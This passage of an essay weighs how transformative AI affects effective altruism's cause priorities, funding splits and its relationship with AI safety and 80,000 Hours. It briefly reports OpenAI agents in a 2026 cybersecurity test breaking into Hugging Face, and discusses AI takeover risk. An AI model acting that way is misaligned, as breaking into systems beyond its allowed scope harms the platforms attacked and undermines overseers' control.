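The first is how many kinds of obstacle a problem has. Solving it may require a discovery, money, a change in the law and a change in what people want. If AI has an 80 percent chance of overcoming each of these four obstacles, and the chances are independent, it has only a 41 percent chance of overcoming all of them. If whatever removes one obstacle also removes the others, the chance stays at 80 percent.

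The second question is whether AI is good at dealing with those obstacles. The essay expressed the most confidence about discovery, was fairly hopeful about costs, and was much less sure about politics and culture. The third is whether opponents will also gain from AI, and the fourth is when the benefits arrive. AI is less likely to reduce the value of a project that helps people this year than one whose benefits arrive in 2050, unless the later benefits come from making the AI transition go better.

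Malaria and the slide of a democracy into dictatorship give very different answers:

| Question | Malaria | A democracy sliding into dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| What are the obstacles? | Better drugs and vaccines, their cost, official approval, delivery and public trust | Mainly political and cultural |
| Is AI good at them? | Strong on discovery, probably useful on cost, unproven on political will | Unproven |
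| Do opponents gain from AI? | Hardly at all | Yes, through surveillance and propaganda |
| When does the benefit arrive? | Tonight for a bed net, in some years for a new vaccine | Soon if campaigners block a bad law, much later if they have to rebuild the courts |

AI could solve the scientific part of the malaria problem, and nobody will use AI to keep malaria going for profit. The test therefore favours buying bed nets now and preparing to deliver new treatments over starting a slow laboratory project.

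But a cure is not always enough. Excellent HIV drugs already exist, yet cuts to American aid have removed much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them. The essay cites an estimate that the aid cuts as a whole will lead to 14 million extra deaths from all causes between 2025 and 2030. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post argued that many other diseases also persist because the people who have them can't pay for the cure. Another commenter thought AI could get around some of the delays by organising factories and deliveries, training workers on the job, and perhaps finding ways to test drugs without human trials. Even if trials and distribution took years, this commenter argued, a cure for cancer might arrive in 2040 instead of 2200. Both commenters could be right, since a five-year delay is small compared with 160 years but still matters a great deal to a charity with patients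 to treat in 2035.

The test favours continued human work against dictatorship, because both sides will have AI. Xia describes the same difficulty for animal advocates in *Asymmetries, AI and animal advocacy*. AI can cut the cost of both meat and meat substitutes, and it can write persuasive advertisements for either side, so the effects may cancel out. Xia suggests looking for areas where one side gains more. The meat industry can already afford the best lobbyists and marketers, for example, so cheap AI expertise might help a poor advocacy group more. Opponents of a dictatorship might gain in the same way, but a government could cut off their access to AI or arrest them. Even if the effects cancel out, campaigners have to keep working, because the side that stops will lose ground.

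### How the essay's view of AI has held up

In mid-2025 the essay described AI as best at problems with a vast number of possible answers, plenty of data and a clear measure of success, and as weaker where the problem was loosely defined or the data were sparse. The essay also acknowledged that language models had already done quite a few things they were predicted to be unable to do.

By late 2026, AI had become much better at the kind of work covered by the essay's most confident claims. OpenAI's models had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. In August 2026 Conrad noted that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had reached the limits of METR's test of how long a task AI can complete, and that METR was building a new one. Conrad also urged grantmakers to use AI to do ten times as much desk research for each grant.

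These advances make much human desk research easier to replace than the essay suggested. The essay's example of work that might still need people was finding out how many farmed chickens have sores on their feet. AI can now do much of the reading and analysis for such a study, but someone still has to inspect the chickens or record them on camera.

The essay's distinction between scientific and political obstacles has held up better. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so the Millennium Prize result fits the essay's description of what AI does best. The result provides little evidence about whether AI could persuade a parliament to fund HIV treatment. We should not conclude that AI would be bad at this. Political success is slow to appear and hard to attribute, so an AI with great political skill might not have shown it yet.

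The essay supposed that aligned AI would obey human laws, so a bad law could prevent it from solving a problem. That supposition has looked less safe since July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Conrad calls the incident a warning shot. People should not assume that powerful AI will respect legal obstacles. But AI that ignores the law is also unlikely to be the aligned AI that was supposed to solve everyone's problems.

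### What if AI replaces the campaigners too?

*The future will be weirder than that* rejects the idea that political obstacles will outlast scientific ones. It argues that because AGI is general, it would speed up laboratory work and also be better than people at campaigning, making policy and planning strategy. There would then be no reason to expect AI to make cultivated meat cheap but leave the farm lobby as powerful as it was in 2026.

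The essay argues that even AI no cleverer than a person in the top 1 percent would put almost everyone out of work, and that the political and economic order would probably not survive. With more powerful AI, humans might lose control of the future. If so, it is a mistake to treat scientific, legal and cultural obstacles as separate, because the same AI could remove them all.

This is a strong objection to using the four questions to predict a world run by superintelligence, but it does not show that AI will solve the other problems. If the farm lobby loses its power, whoever controls the AI, or the AI itself, will decide what happens to the farms and might keep them. Who gains that control may depend on the laws and governments that exist beforehand, which is another reason to care about present politics.

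The objection also depends on how quickly AI becomes able to do everything. In 2026, AI models were solving famous problems in mathematics while human legislators still made the laws. That may not last, but while it does, a charity needs to know which obstacles remain. In the comments, the objector accepted that AGI might not come soon and that this possibility was worth planning for. The objector also saw some merit in prioritising traditional animal work with near-term benefits because AI is so unpredictable. The criticism was aimed at a plan that assumes revolutionary technology and unchanged politics. It is a reason to make shorter-term plans and give more attention to who controls AI, but not to abandon every other cause.

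### If other work keeps its value

The three arguments are not the main case for AI safety. A commenter on the essay by Clatterbuck and her co-author agreed that plenty of other work was about as valuable as before, but thought this almost irrelevant. The commenter prioritised AI because it is a big deal, so work on making it go better does more good. If AI work does more good than nearly all the alternatives anyway, it hardly matters how much AI reduces their value.

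Clatterbuck replied that the essay was deliberately limited to a narrower, more manageable question, but she doubted that AI always outweighs other work. She said there might be very large opportunities in factory farming or climate change that AI would do little to address. AI could also make some projects more valuable, such as controls on the ingredients for biological weapons. She added that donors should consider what others already fund and what they themselves are good at. The commenter doubted that AI makes many projects more valuable, because an idea that looked great without AI will not usually look better once AI is taken into account. That seems generally right, though some work on pandemics and nuclear war is an exception.

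A rough calculation shows why the commenter's position is hard to dismiss. At the 2016 estimate of $100 for each year of life, $10 million spent on bed nets saves about 100,000 years. If extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the 8 billion people alive today, the total loss is 320 billion years, not counting people who have not yet been born. A $10 million AI grant therefore does as much good as the nets if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3.2 million.

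Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, and that $10 billion of safety work would cut that risk by a tenth. Each $10 million grant then lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 on average, which makes the grant 32 times as good as the nets. If the donor puts the risk at only 1 percent, the AI grant is still about three times as good.

If the grant has a 55 percent chance of helping and a 45 percent chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if it were certain to help. The donor who puts the risk at 10 percent should still prefer AI, by about three to one, but the donor who puts it at 1 percent should now prefer the nets. Neither donor can test by experiment whether a grant changed the risk by one in a million, so they have to rely on judgement.

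The result also depends on leaving animals out. Grilo estimates that shrimp stunning is 64,300 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, so a donor who accepts this estimate would need AI to have an advantage far larger than 32 times before choosing it. A longtermist might find such an advantage by counting future generations. AI therefore outweighs other causes for many donors, but not for every donor who reasons carefully.

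Rethink Priorities (2026) gave a broader answer when it launched a fund that divides donations among causes. It was highly sceptical that any one cause is clearly superior, because concentrating all resources on one requires extreme confidence about moral weights, the effects of our actions and how to treat risk. It also argued that donors should compare projects, since they pay for specific projects and these differ enormously within a cause. This is a good reply to anyone who wants AI to receive all the money, but the commenter had claimed only that AI projects are nearly always the better choice, and comparing projects might support that claim. The commenter has the stronger argument that AI outweighs other causes for donors who care mainly about people and think money can reduce the risk from AI even slightly. Their preference for AI should weaken as funding grows and the best opportunities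 run out.

### If other work loses half its value or more

Another commenter proposed a middle position, that transformative AI removes perhaps 50 to 90 percent of the expected value of other causes. Even if work on factory farming kept 30 percent of its value, a funder might have to move a lot of money elsewhere. Clatterbuck agreed that the prospect of AI solving a problem could take "chunks" out of the value of many projects, but she did not want to apply one percentage to all of them.

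Karnofsky's guess about diminishing returns, that ten times the money accomplishes about twice as much, makes it possible to estimate how much money should move. On that guess, the good a cause does is roughly:

good done = value of the cause × money^0.3

The exponent is 0.3 because 10^0.3 is about 2. At the best split, the last dollar does equal good in both causes, so the ratio between their budgets equals the ratio between their values raised to the power 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. If a funder would otherwise divide the budget equally between AI and other work, the split changes as follows:

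| Value that other work loses | Other work's share of the budget | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 27% | 73% |
| 70% | 15% | 85% |
| 90% | 4% | 96% |

At the bottom of its range, the intermediate position therefore still costs other causes almost half their money, and at the top it is nearly as drastic as the extreme position. With a fixed budget, only the ratio between the two values matters, so undercutting and outweighing shift money in the same way. For example, the first loss in the table has the same effect as a discovery that AI work is twice as valuable as the funder thought.

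This supports the commenter on how much a partial loss matters, but it supports Clatterbuck on how to apply it. In the earlier example with a five-year median, saving a child kept 91 percent of its value and raising an income for 40 years kept 18 percent. A uniform 70 percent cut would take money from nets, which had lost little of their value. A funder who applied a separate figure to each project would move money from income programmes to both AI and nets.

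### The risk of changing too little

A third commenter accepted that there was much more to do than technical safety research, but worried that readers of the essay might ask whether AI makes their present work useless, answer no, and make a few small adjustments. The commenter thought it more important to ask whether they could do substantially more good elsewhere, given their values, and would be surprised if the most important causes were almost the same under short timelines as under long ones.

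Clatterbuck acknowledged the risk but did not want to correct one mistake by encouraging the opposite one. She conceded that the essay had not worked out which causes would remain important under short timelines, and thought that doing so would be a good project for the very near future if timelines were short.

The worry is justified, because a project can do well on all four of the essay's questions and still be a poor choice. The director of a deworming charity might respond to AI by focusing more on children's health now and less on their future wages. The programme's value would then depend less on the labour market of 2050, but the same money might do far more good if spent on bed nets or pandemic detection.

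Conrad expects expertise, personal identity and the way organisations work to keep most grantmakers for animals or global health in their present fields. Expertise is a good reason to stay because it affects how much good a person can do, but identity is not. A grantmaker who can't tell whether expertise or identity is keeping them in their field could ask what they would advise a new graduate with the same values and forecasts to work on. If the answer is AI, the grantmaker's experience has to add enough to the good they can do in their present field to justify staying.

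## Does a separate AI cause misdescribe effective altruism's principles?

Under cause neutrality, identifying with a field is not a reason to stay in it. Some EA members think the movement's list of causes encourages people to stay for that reason anyway, because it puts AI beside poverty and animals as if all three were just things a person might care about.

Their argument starts from how EA describes itself. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* lists four central principles. Scope sensitivity means that helping many individuals matters more than helping a few. Impartiality means giving no extra weight to those who resemble us or live near us in space or time. A scout mindset is the habit of looking for the truth instead of defending one's own ideas. Recognition of tradeoffs means accepting that limited time and money force people to choose. None of the four names a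 specific cause, such as malaria, hen welfare or AI. The centre promotes "principles over conclusions" because it is more confident in the principles than in most of the projects members pursue, and because its best guesses may change as the world does.

From there, the argument has four steps:

1. EA consists of a question, how to do the most good, and a method for answering it. Its causes are provisional answers.
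2. People disagree about hens partly because they disagree about whose suffering matters. They disagree about AI largely because they expect different things to happen.
3. A list that puts AI beside poverty and animals makes this disagreement about facts look like a difference in what people care about.
4. People rarely challenge each other's concerns as they would challenge a prediction. So staff in other causes leave the forecast to the AI staff, and the AI staff stop asking whether their own work does the most good.

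Suppose two donors both want to save as many people alive today as they can. One thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone and funds bed nets. The other thinks the chance is 10 percent and funds AI safety. Given the earlier rough estimate of what AI grants achieve, each donor is making the right choice by their own estimate of the risk. But a list of causes makes it look as if the first donor cares about the poor and the second about the far future. If they realised they disagreed about a probability, they could compare their reasons, and one of them might move their money.

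The centre's page on its principles says EA members disagree substantially because they have different values and methods. It doesn't mention different predictions, which explain much of the disagreement about AI.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because every cause depends on facts. A donor who learned that mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide on bed nets might stop paying for nets, but nobody would conclude that malaria is a set of predictions rather than a cause. The AI forecast is unusual in how many other causes it affects. Insecticide resistance doesn't affect the value of a campaign against battery cages, but transformative AI could change the value of both the campaign and the nets.

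People also disagree about AI for reasons other than facts. An editorial from *The Economist*, which ran in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026), objected that nobody can really weigh the interests of billions of people far into the future. It also objected to the crude arithmetic by which extinction is so terrible that even a small chance of it outweighs the suffering of people alive now. Someone could accept a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still refuse to let it decide where all the money goes. Treating AI as a separate cause describes this disagreement fairly well, because it is about method and perhaps values.

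### What the principles-first policy rules out

The board of the Centre for Effective Altruism was open to changing direction when it was looking for a new head, according to *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), a progress report by Zachary Robinson, who got the job, and his chief of staff. In their strategy for 2025 and 2026, they rejected closing the organisation, breaking it up or renaming it. Robinson's first major decision was to keep the principles-first policy, which means promoting EA's method and letting the choice of causes follow from it.

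In a 2024 post, Robinson stated the policy: "EA is not AI safety; EA is not longtermism; EA is not effective giving". He gave his own career as an example of its value. A friend had spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, but Robinson came to see the subject as a delusion of privileged technology workers. He changed his mind after many hours of conversation with people who shared his values, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. This is one person's story, and Robinson accepts that others find a specific cause more appealing than abstract principles.

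A principles-first approach doesn't mean giving each cause equal attention. About a third of the main-stage content at the centre's 2023 EA Global conferences covered questions common to all causes, such as how to choose between them. Of the rest, 64 percent was about existential risk, 21 percent about global health and development, and 15 percent about animal welfare. Existential risk therefore took up about 43 percent of all main-stage content, and animal welfare about 10 percent. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, though he sometimes worried that it could get too much.

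The centre's introductory course also shows how a list of causes can shape what newcomers learn. The first three weeks use examples from global health and animal welfare, and the next three cover longtermism and the risks from AI. A student could easily finish the weeks on poverty without considering how AI might affect poor countries.

MacAskill strongly supports a principles-first approach to EA but worries that people use it as cover for promoting the same causes as before. He compares EA to Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups in any industry if it expects them to make enough money. MacAskill believed that about 90 percent of its recent companies worked on AI, although the only published figure he found was over 50 percent, for early 2024. Similarly, EA could be entirely neutral between causes and still do most of its work on AI.

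Cause neutrality therefore rules out treating the list of causes as settled, but it gives no reason to keep AI a small part of EA or to take it off the list. MacAskill says people sometimes describe him as having switched from EA to AI. He rejects that description because he thinks he is doing what EA's principles recommend in a rapidly changing world. He also thinks it is confused to treat AI as a cause area, yet he has proposed adding eleven areas to EA's usual list, from the rights of AI systems to the governance of space. Most of them are about AI. These views are compatible because people can use a forecast about AI to work out which problems to expect, then list each one as its own cause area.

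### Have people in AI safety stopped asking?

Matt Reardon, who described the "tidal wave" of people now identifying only with AI safety, worries that they will forget why they chose that cause, but does not claim that it was the wrong choice. A young idealist who enters politics may make compromises to gain influence and end up voting for things that once seemed indefensible. AI safety organisations could similarly lose sight of their purpose if they take on more conventional projects to win allies, intending to use their influence against existential risk later.

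The label "AI safety" can cover racist chatbots, petty scams and copyright as well as extinction risk. Reardon repeatedly met people who had completed an introductory AI course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction. Someone who asks only whether a project counts as AI safety may therefore spend years on work that would rank far below bed nets by EA's principles.

Reardon's main illustration is a retreat of about 25 people, held by a former EA group that had taken a neutral name. Only three or four were vegetarian, where Reardon would once have expected about 70 percent, and attendees responded to a talk on giving money away with polite confusion. Reardon calls the account fictionalised, so it is evidence of little beyond Reardon's own impression. Reardon also grants that many people who drop the EA name are not making a mistake, and does not think there is a crisis yet.

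A reader suggested several ways an organisation could lose its purpose. It might keep gathering influence without ever using it. It might hire people who care less about catastrophe, until those who care most give up and leave. Or its staff might pursue status. Within EA, people gain status by reducing existential risk, but in the wider world they gain more by building better products or taking up fashionable issues. The reader suspected that status was the most common cause. Reardon thought all of these were happening and reinforcing one another, and has since begun a project to revive in-person EA communities.

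Another EA Forum member, citing several years of contact with AI safety people, argued that those within EA share a narrow worldview centred on AI. According to the post, people who find AGI frightening are more likely to enter the field. As they become senior, they choose the research questions and fund others who share their views, and newcomers learn to treat each rise in a model's test scores as evidence of danger. Its example was a common question in the field, "what's your threat model?" Anyone who doubts that AI will try to take over can't answer it without first rejecting its premise.

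Someone who had attended an AI safety conference outside EA replied that people there thought a catastrophe was likely enough to be worth preventing, but not nearly certain, and that they also worried about inequality, war, pandemics and climate change. The critic agreed and limited the criticism to AI safety people in EA. Another reader, new to the field, pointed out that many EA members expect AI to be very disruptive whether or not it kills anyone. The critic saw this as a variation on the same worldview, since people often moved between such positions but rarely stopped putting AI at the centre.

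The critic also argued that test scores reveal very little about risks, a claim that looks much weaker now. *The Economist* reports that OpenAI scrapped plans to release a model in September 2026 because it seemed too dangerous in testing, and that many recent incidents resemble scenarios that EA blogs described years ago. The argument about selection doesn't depend on any of this, because when a field mainly attracts people who already believe something, their agreement is weak evidence for it, even if the belief is true.

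The habit of not asking is not unique to AI. A researcher who worked alongside colleagues from several causes observed that single-cause organisations very rarely announce that their work has become less important, because fundraising gives them a strong incentive not to. A malaria charity has the same incentive, as does any organisation with a target for moving people into particular jobs, even one that promotes principles.

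A former manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism regrets that it used to judge grants to local groups mainly by looking for members who had gone on to jobs that might do a lot of good. A group organiser could then lose funding if a student they advised on careers reached an unexpected conclusion. The former manager suspected the practice was still fairly common. In 2025, the centre aimed for growth of 7.5 to 10 percent at each level of involvement in its programmes and achieved 20 to 25 percent. Those figures don't measure whether the new people are thinking for themselves. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), a departing staff member expected that from 2027 the centre's strategy would start to cover the part of EA that involves figuring out how to do the most good.

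### Why give AI its own staff and budget?

Judging whether a new method can detect deception in a language model takes different knowledge from judging whether a ministry can deliver bed nets before the rainy season. An AI safety grantmaker needs to read technical papers, know which research groups are reliable, and notice when a new model makes last year's approach obsolete. Few people could do all of that and also keep up with work on malaria.

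Effective Altruism Funds, which merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2025, gives some idea of what a dedicated specialist can achieve. Its Animal Welfare Fund had a full-time chair and raised $9.9 million that year, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Its other three funds were in maintenance mode until the centre could hire leaders for them. Other factors, such as donors' growing interest in animals, may explain part of the difference, but a fund is unlikely to find good new projects with nobody in charge.

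In the 2023 memo *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se*, Arden Koehler, who runs the web programme at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, tentatively favoured a modest shift of resources towards particular fields. Koehler found some of the reasons for this strong. AI safety and pandemic prevention were becoming mainstream, and EA members had gained the expertise to work on them directly. Searching for new problems was also less useful if people had good reason to be more confident that some problems mattered far more than others. A commenter added that people can easily discuss EA in the abstract and believe they are doing good, but they soon find out where they are wrong when they work on a concrete problem.

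Separate budgets also protect donors who disagree about values or evidence, which is the purpose of worldview diversification. A health team that wants evidence from randomised trials can keep buying bednets without first refuting the argument that AI work outweighs everything else, and the AI team can fund research that no trial could justify.

But people working on different causes can still work together when those causes are funded separately. The researcher who criticised single-cause organisations had seen the benefits of working with colleagues from other causes. Global health researchers became more willing to accept risk, and climate researchers had to compare climate change with other dangers.

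Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also affect how EA should organise itself. Another commenter on Koehler's memo thought a movement devoted to AI safety looked better if AGI was less than ten years away, and a general EA movement if it was more than thirty. Over several decades, priorities may change many times, and recruits have time to recruit others. A reply questioned whether adaptability matters less when time is short. If companies built the first conscious AI a year before society's values became fixed, only people willing to drop everything could respond in time. If those values took a century to become fixed, the welfare of conscious AI would become an ordinary academic field without EA's help.

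A student who is 18 now may need five years before they can contribute much to AI safety, and so would miss half of a ten-year window. By this reasoning, a university group that expects AGI very soon has less reason to train AI safety specialists than an employer has to hire experienced ones. Its members might do more good by learning to compare causes, which would still be useful if AGI came later than expected.

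None of these reasons for a separate AI team requires its members to have different values from anyone else in EA. A hospital can have an infection control team with its own budget while its surgeons still have to wash their hands, and nobody infers from this that surgeons don't care about infection. A separate heading for AI would be just as harmless if the health and animal teams used the forecast in their own plans and the AI team still had to show that its grants did more good than the alternatives.

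### Should EA and AI safety part?

Some people would go further and separate the two communities, because many people who could help with AI safety want nothing to do with EA. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed AI researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared the feeling to suspicion of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". A researcher can study deception in AI systems without holding any view about animal welfare or future generations, and may be put off by an invitation that seems to include such views.

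Koehler's 2023 memo quotes two prominent EA figures with similar views. Karnofsky complained that EA combined very different things under a label that seemed self-righteous and "punchable". Niel, a colleague of Koehler's at 80,000 Hours, thought a group that simply said it was trying to make powerful AI go well could avoid many arguments about whose cause mattered more. Koehler was less persuaded, because Koehler thought confronting those arguments improves people's thinking.

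A scandal in one cause can also harm another. Robinson acknowledges that misconduct by someone in AI safety can damage the credibility of animal campaigners who have never met them. Politics now adds to the risk. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked EA for promoting AI "doom". A malaria charity that needs American government support has an obvious reason to avoid being linked to that dispute.

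Others want AI safety to be free of EA for nearly the opposite reason. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants humanists to lead instead, because EA is too closely tied to the AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. *The Economist* points out that EA members helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed people who understood the dangers should control the technology, and that the extra competition has probably sped up its development. If EA's influence did speed up AI, AI safety would benefit from critics with no ties to the movement or the companies.

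Separating AI safety from EA could also protect EA. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Tom Barnes tentatively preferred that each grow into new fields. A reader agreed, fearing that AI safety would stifle EA's ideas, which are still young and unknown to most of the world.

Koehler's 2023 memo gives several reasons for keeping a shared movement. People who meet colleagues from other fields find it easier to change fields and to ask whether a whole field is a good idea. They are also more likely to notice problems that fall between fields, such as how AI affects the risk of nuclear war. If EA split into separate fields now, it would be harder to attract people from other causes to the best one later, and harder to correct an early mistake about how many people each field needs.

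AI safety has already benefited from that freedom to move, since many of the members who had changed causes by 2019 had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risk. If global health had been a separate community since 2009, some of today's AI safety researchers would probably still be working on malaria. People can also help another field without changing jobs. Robinson mentions that AI safety advocates have asked experienced animal campaigners how to approach regulation and persuade companies to adopt voluntary standards.

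In a later memo, Koehler argued that AI work itself needs EA's ideas. Nobody yet has a reliable method for making AGI go well that more money and staff could scale up. Koehler compared the effort to a start-up still testing products rather than a factory producing them. People therefore have to keep checking whether their work helps, and more often if AI speeds up. They will also face questions that ordinary morality leaves unanswered, such as whether to give AI systems rights. Because AI offers so much money and power, a community that rewards people for doing the right thing could help them resist temptation.

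Koehler compared EA with some possible replacements. The rationalist community is flexible and interested in AI, but focuses more on thinking clearly than on doing good. AI safety professionals outside EA are less inclined to reconsider their goals from first principles. The School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to take up morally important careers, did not seem to focus on AI at all. Koehler thought a new movement might suit the task better than EA, but would probably take too long to build.

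One commenter rejected this picture of EA, calling its AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic". The commenter argued that EA members always find a reason to support the company and never question its agenda, whatever the movement's principles recommend. Another commenter answered that EA members were over-represented in the least glamorous work. In that commenter's experience, they made up under a quarter of the staff policing misuse at leading AI companies, but over 80 percent of the staff on the scrappiest safety projects.

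These are personal impressions, and both could be accurate, since a movement can supply staff to a rich company and to its poorly funded critics. But the objection exposes a gap in Koehler's argument. EA's principles can help people resist money and status only if those people are willing to conclude that a well-paid job is doing harm. If the movement's advisers and the people at its conferences all treat that job as a success, its principles are unlikely to help anyone resist.

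Koehler makes a stronger case that AI safety needs people who keep questioning their work than that everyone in AI safety must join EA. An engineer who secures a company's servers against theft can do excellent work without comparing causes, but whoever decides how many such engineers to fund should compare them with everything else the money could buy. The two communities can therefore recruit separately without much loss, as long as funders and career advisers still consider both.

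### What falls between the budgets

The most serious practical problem with separate headings is that a project can be good for two reasons and fail to qualify under either. Suppose a foundation's AI team and health team each reject any grant that does less than 100 units of good per $1 million, and each team counts only its own kind of benefit. A $1 million project to help poor countries prepare for sudden job losses does 60 units of good by keeping governments stable enough to cooperate on AI, and another 60 by protecting their health budgets. Both teams turn it down, even though its total of 120 units is more than the weakest grants either team makes.

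Large effects of AI that stop short of catastrophe are especially likely to be overlooked in this way. A collapse in outsourcing jobs wouldn't end civilisation, so it may seem too small for a team that exists to prevent extinction. The health team may consider it too speculative, or assume that the AI team is handling it. Coefficient Giving tried to fill this gap with its 2026 request for projects on health, science and growth in a world with transformative AI. The request shows that a funder can do this without abolishing its AI team, but also that the gap was large enough to need dedicated funding.

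A student who decides to "work on AI" will tend to find the part of the problem that already has the most people, whereas someone concerned with neglectedness would look for the parts with fewer. MacAskill noted that a new technical safety researcher at some companies could earn around $1 million a year, including shares, and that fellowships such as MATS provided a steady supply of candidates. There was almost no such route into work on preventing AI-enabled coups or on the rights of AI systems.

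MacAskill and Toby Ord discussed why even someone very worried about an AI takeover should care about the other problems. If the future is worth nothing after a takeover, its expected value as a share of the best possible future is:

expected value = (1 − chance of takeover) × (1 − share of value lost to other problems)

Suppose the chance of a takeover is 90 percent, and other problems would destroy half the value of a future without a takeover. The expected value is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent. Halving the chance of a takeover raises the expected value to 0.55 × 0.5, or 27.5 percent. Halving the loss from the other problems as well raises it to 0.55 × 0.75, about 41 percent. Eliminating the takeover risk alone would raise it to 50 percent, but MacAskill thought halving both was probably easier.

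The calculation leaves out how hard it is to make progress on the other problems, and someone convinced that a takeover is close may still think everything else should wait. But it shows why a budget called "AI safety" can be too narrow even for an AI pessimist.

More headings would fill some gaps, but they would also create a danger. The cryptographer and forum commenter Wei Dai thought some of MacAskill's problems might be impossible to solve in time without a decades-long pause in AI development. Protecting AI systems from suffering, for example, may require an understanding of consciousness that philosophers have sought for centuries. If EA builds a field around such a problem, people's jobs and reputations will depend on the claim that they are solving it, and they may resist the conclusion that only a pause would help.

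Putting several risks under one heading makes them compete, as in the earlier example of a foundation that paid for more AI work by cutting its spending on pandemics and nuclear war. Similarly, if a conference reserves a fixed number of hours for existential risk, an extra talk on AI may replace one on pandemics. Coefficient Giving's separate biosecurity team reduces the competition for funding.

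Budget headings can also limit an organisation that tries to represent every cause. In 2024, most of the Centre for Effective Altruism's money came from the Open Philanthropy team that builds the catastrophic risk field. Robinson wrote that it would probably feel wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. He wanted more varied funding and hoped to do more for animals and global health, but he expected funders in those fields to be less willing to fund community building. The centre's mix of events therefore reflected both which budget its money came from and what its staff thought would do the most good.

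Defenders of a separate AI cause need an answer to these problems. A foundation could let two teams share the cost of a grant, or set aside money for projects that neither team can justify alone. It could also set its pandemic budget separately from its AI budget. These reforms are fairly easy, but they require someone whose job is to consider grants across causes.

### How outsiders describe EA

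*The Economist* wrote in October 2026 that many in EA now see stopping AI from wiping out humanity as the urgent ethical duty. It called EA the century's big idea, praised its members' success in predicting the rapid progress of AI, and expressed concern about the power they might gain by controlling the technology. Less friendly commentators use cruder labels. AFP quotes the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, calling EA "The AI Doomsday Cartel", and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has described organisations with ties to EA as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

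Robinson told AFP that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", given how much more money goes to global health. Olvera (2026) makes a similar defence in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, citing an estimate that GiveWell's work has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children, and crediting EA with being the first big funder of the American movement to build more housing. Olvera thinks that the public judges EA by its loudest minority and that many members, including some in AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone.

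Robinson and Olvera are right that bed nets are a large part of what EA does. But the spending doesn't fully refute the claim that EA has become AI safety. One EA Forum writer complained that grants for animal welfare make little difference to their experience of conferences, podcasts and online discussions, where AI increasingly dominates. People who expect AI to kill everyone may well be a minority, but a clear majority of respondents to the 2024 survey gave AI risks high priority.

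Listing AI as a separate cause may even help Robinson's case, because he can then point to it as one cause among several. If EA instead treated AI as a forecast that matters to every cause, its members would talk about AI more, including in meetings about malaria and hen welfare. MacAskill, for instance, suggested that the transition to a world with AGI might take up half of EA's online public debate. More discussion of AI could lead to better grants, but it would be unlikely to persuade newspapers that EA is about more than AI.

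## Have funders and advisers changed course?

An organisation that expects transformative AI can move into AI work, or it can stay with a cause such as malaria or hen welfare and change how it works on it. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, announced in March 2025 that it would focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. Since then, EA's largest grantmaker has promised billions of dollars for global health, partly because it expects its main funder and other donors to give much more to that cause in the coming years.

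### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, so its order of priorities did not change. But its staff now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They believed they had limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms were in place. The organization also lacked the staff to cover AI well while still covering everything else.

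The charity would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and would spend less time building the EA community. It kept its old articles online, went ahead with a book version of its general career guide, and continued to list jobs unrelated to AI on its job board, though more selectively. It would judge new material by how much it helped AI go better, even if AI wasn't the main subject. An article on preventing pandemics could qualify because AI may make pandemics more likely.

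In the announcement, 80,000 Hours also suggested that people working on other causes check that their plans fit their own AI timelines, choose projects that pay off sooner, or revise their theory of change to allow for transformative AI. It did not think everyone should work on AI. But it had stopped most of its research on other causes, so it could offer little help to, for example, a hen welfare campaigner working out what to change.

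One critic, who worked on AI full-time, pointed out that shorter timelines do not show that AGI is more dangerous. The critic also thought that putting existential risk first might require a "fanatical" willingness to bet on tiny probabilities, and that a general EA organisation should therefore not concentrate so heavily on it. 80,000 Hours replied that the risks were high enough to come first without that willingness, although one might need to care somewhat about future beings. The critic is right that when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be are separate predictions, but an earlier arrival makes the same danger more urgent because it leaves less time to address it.

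Other commenters would have preferred a new organisation for AI careers. They doubted that smaller projects could soon replace a site that had thirteen years of work behind it, ranked highly in searches and was trusted by people in every cause. Staff answered that they had to decide what to do with the people and website they already had, and that the website did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. Arden Koehler said they were still considering a second website but leaned weakly against it. Koehler thought a charity with no prior loyalty to any cause should tell its readers which problems it finds most pressing.

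An organiser of the EA group at the University of Chicago said the group had always asked students to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours at the end of its introductory course, but would now probably have to send them elsewhere. Someone replied that if the charity had strong views about where its advice should lead, being open about them was better than "the mere appearance of openness". That is true, but the organiser still needs somewhere to send students who haven't chosen a cause. Staff and other commenters suggested Probably Good, a smaller careers charity.

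Koehler also answered a critic who thought 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring the comparison of causes finished. She said that organisations have always needed some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. A malaria charity similarly counts the nets it delivers without constantly asking whether malaria is the right problem. It does need to ask sometimes, though, and the critics wanted to know what would make 80,000 Hours reconsider its own choice of cause.

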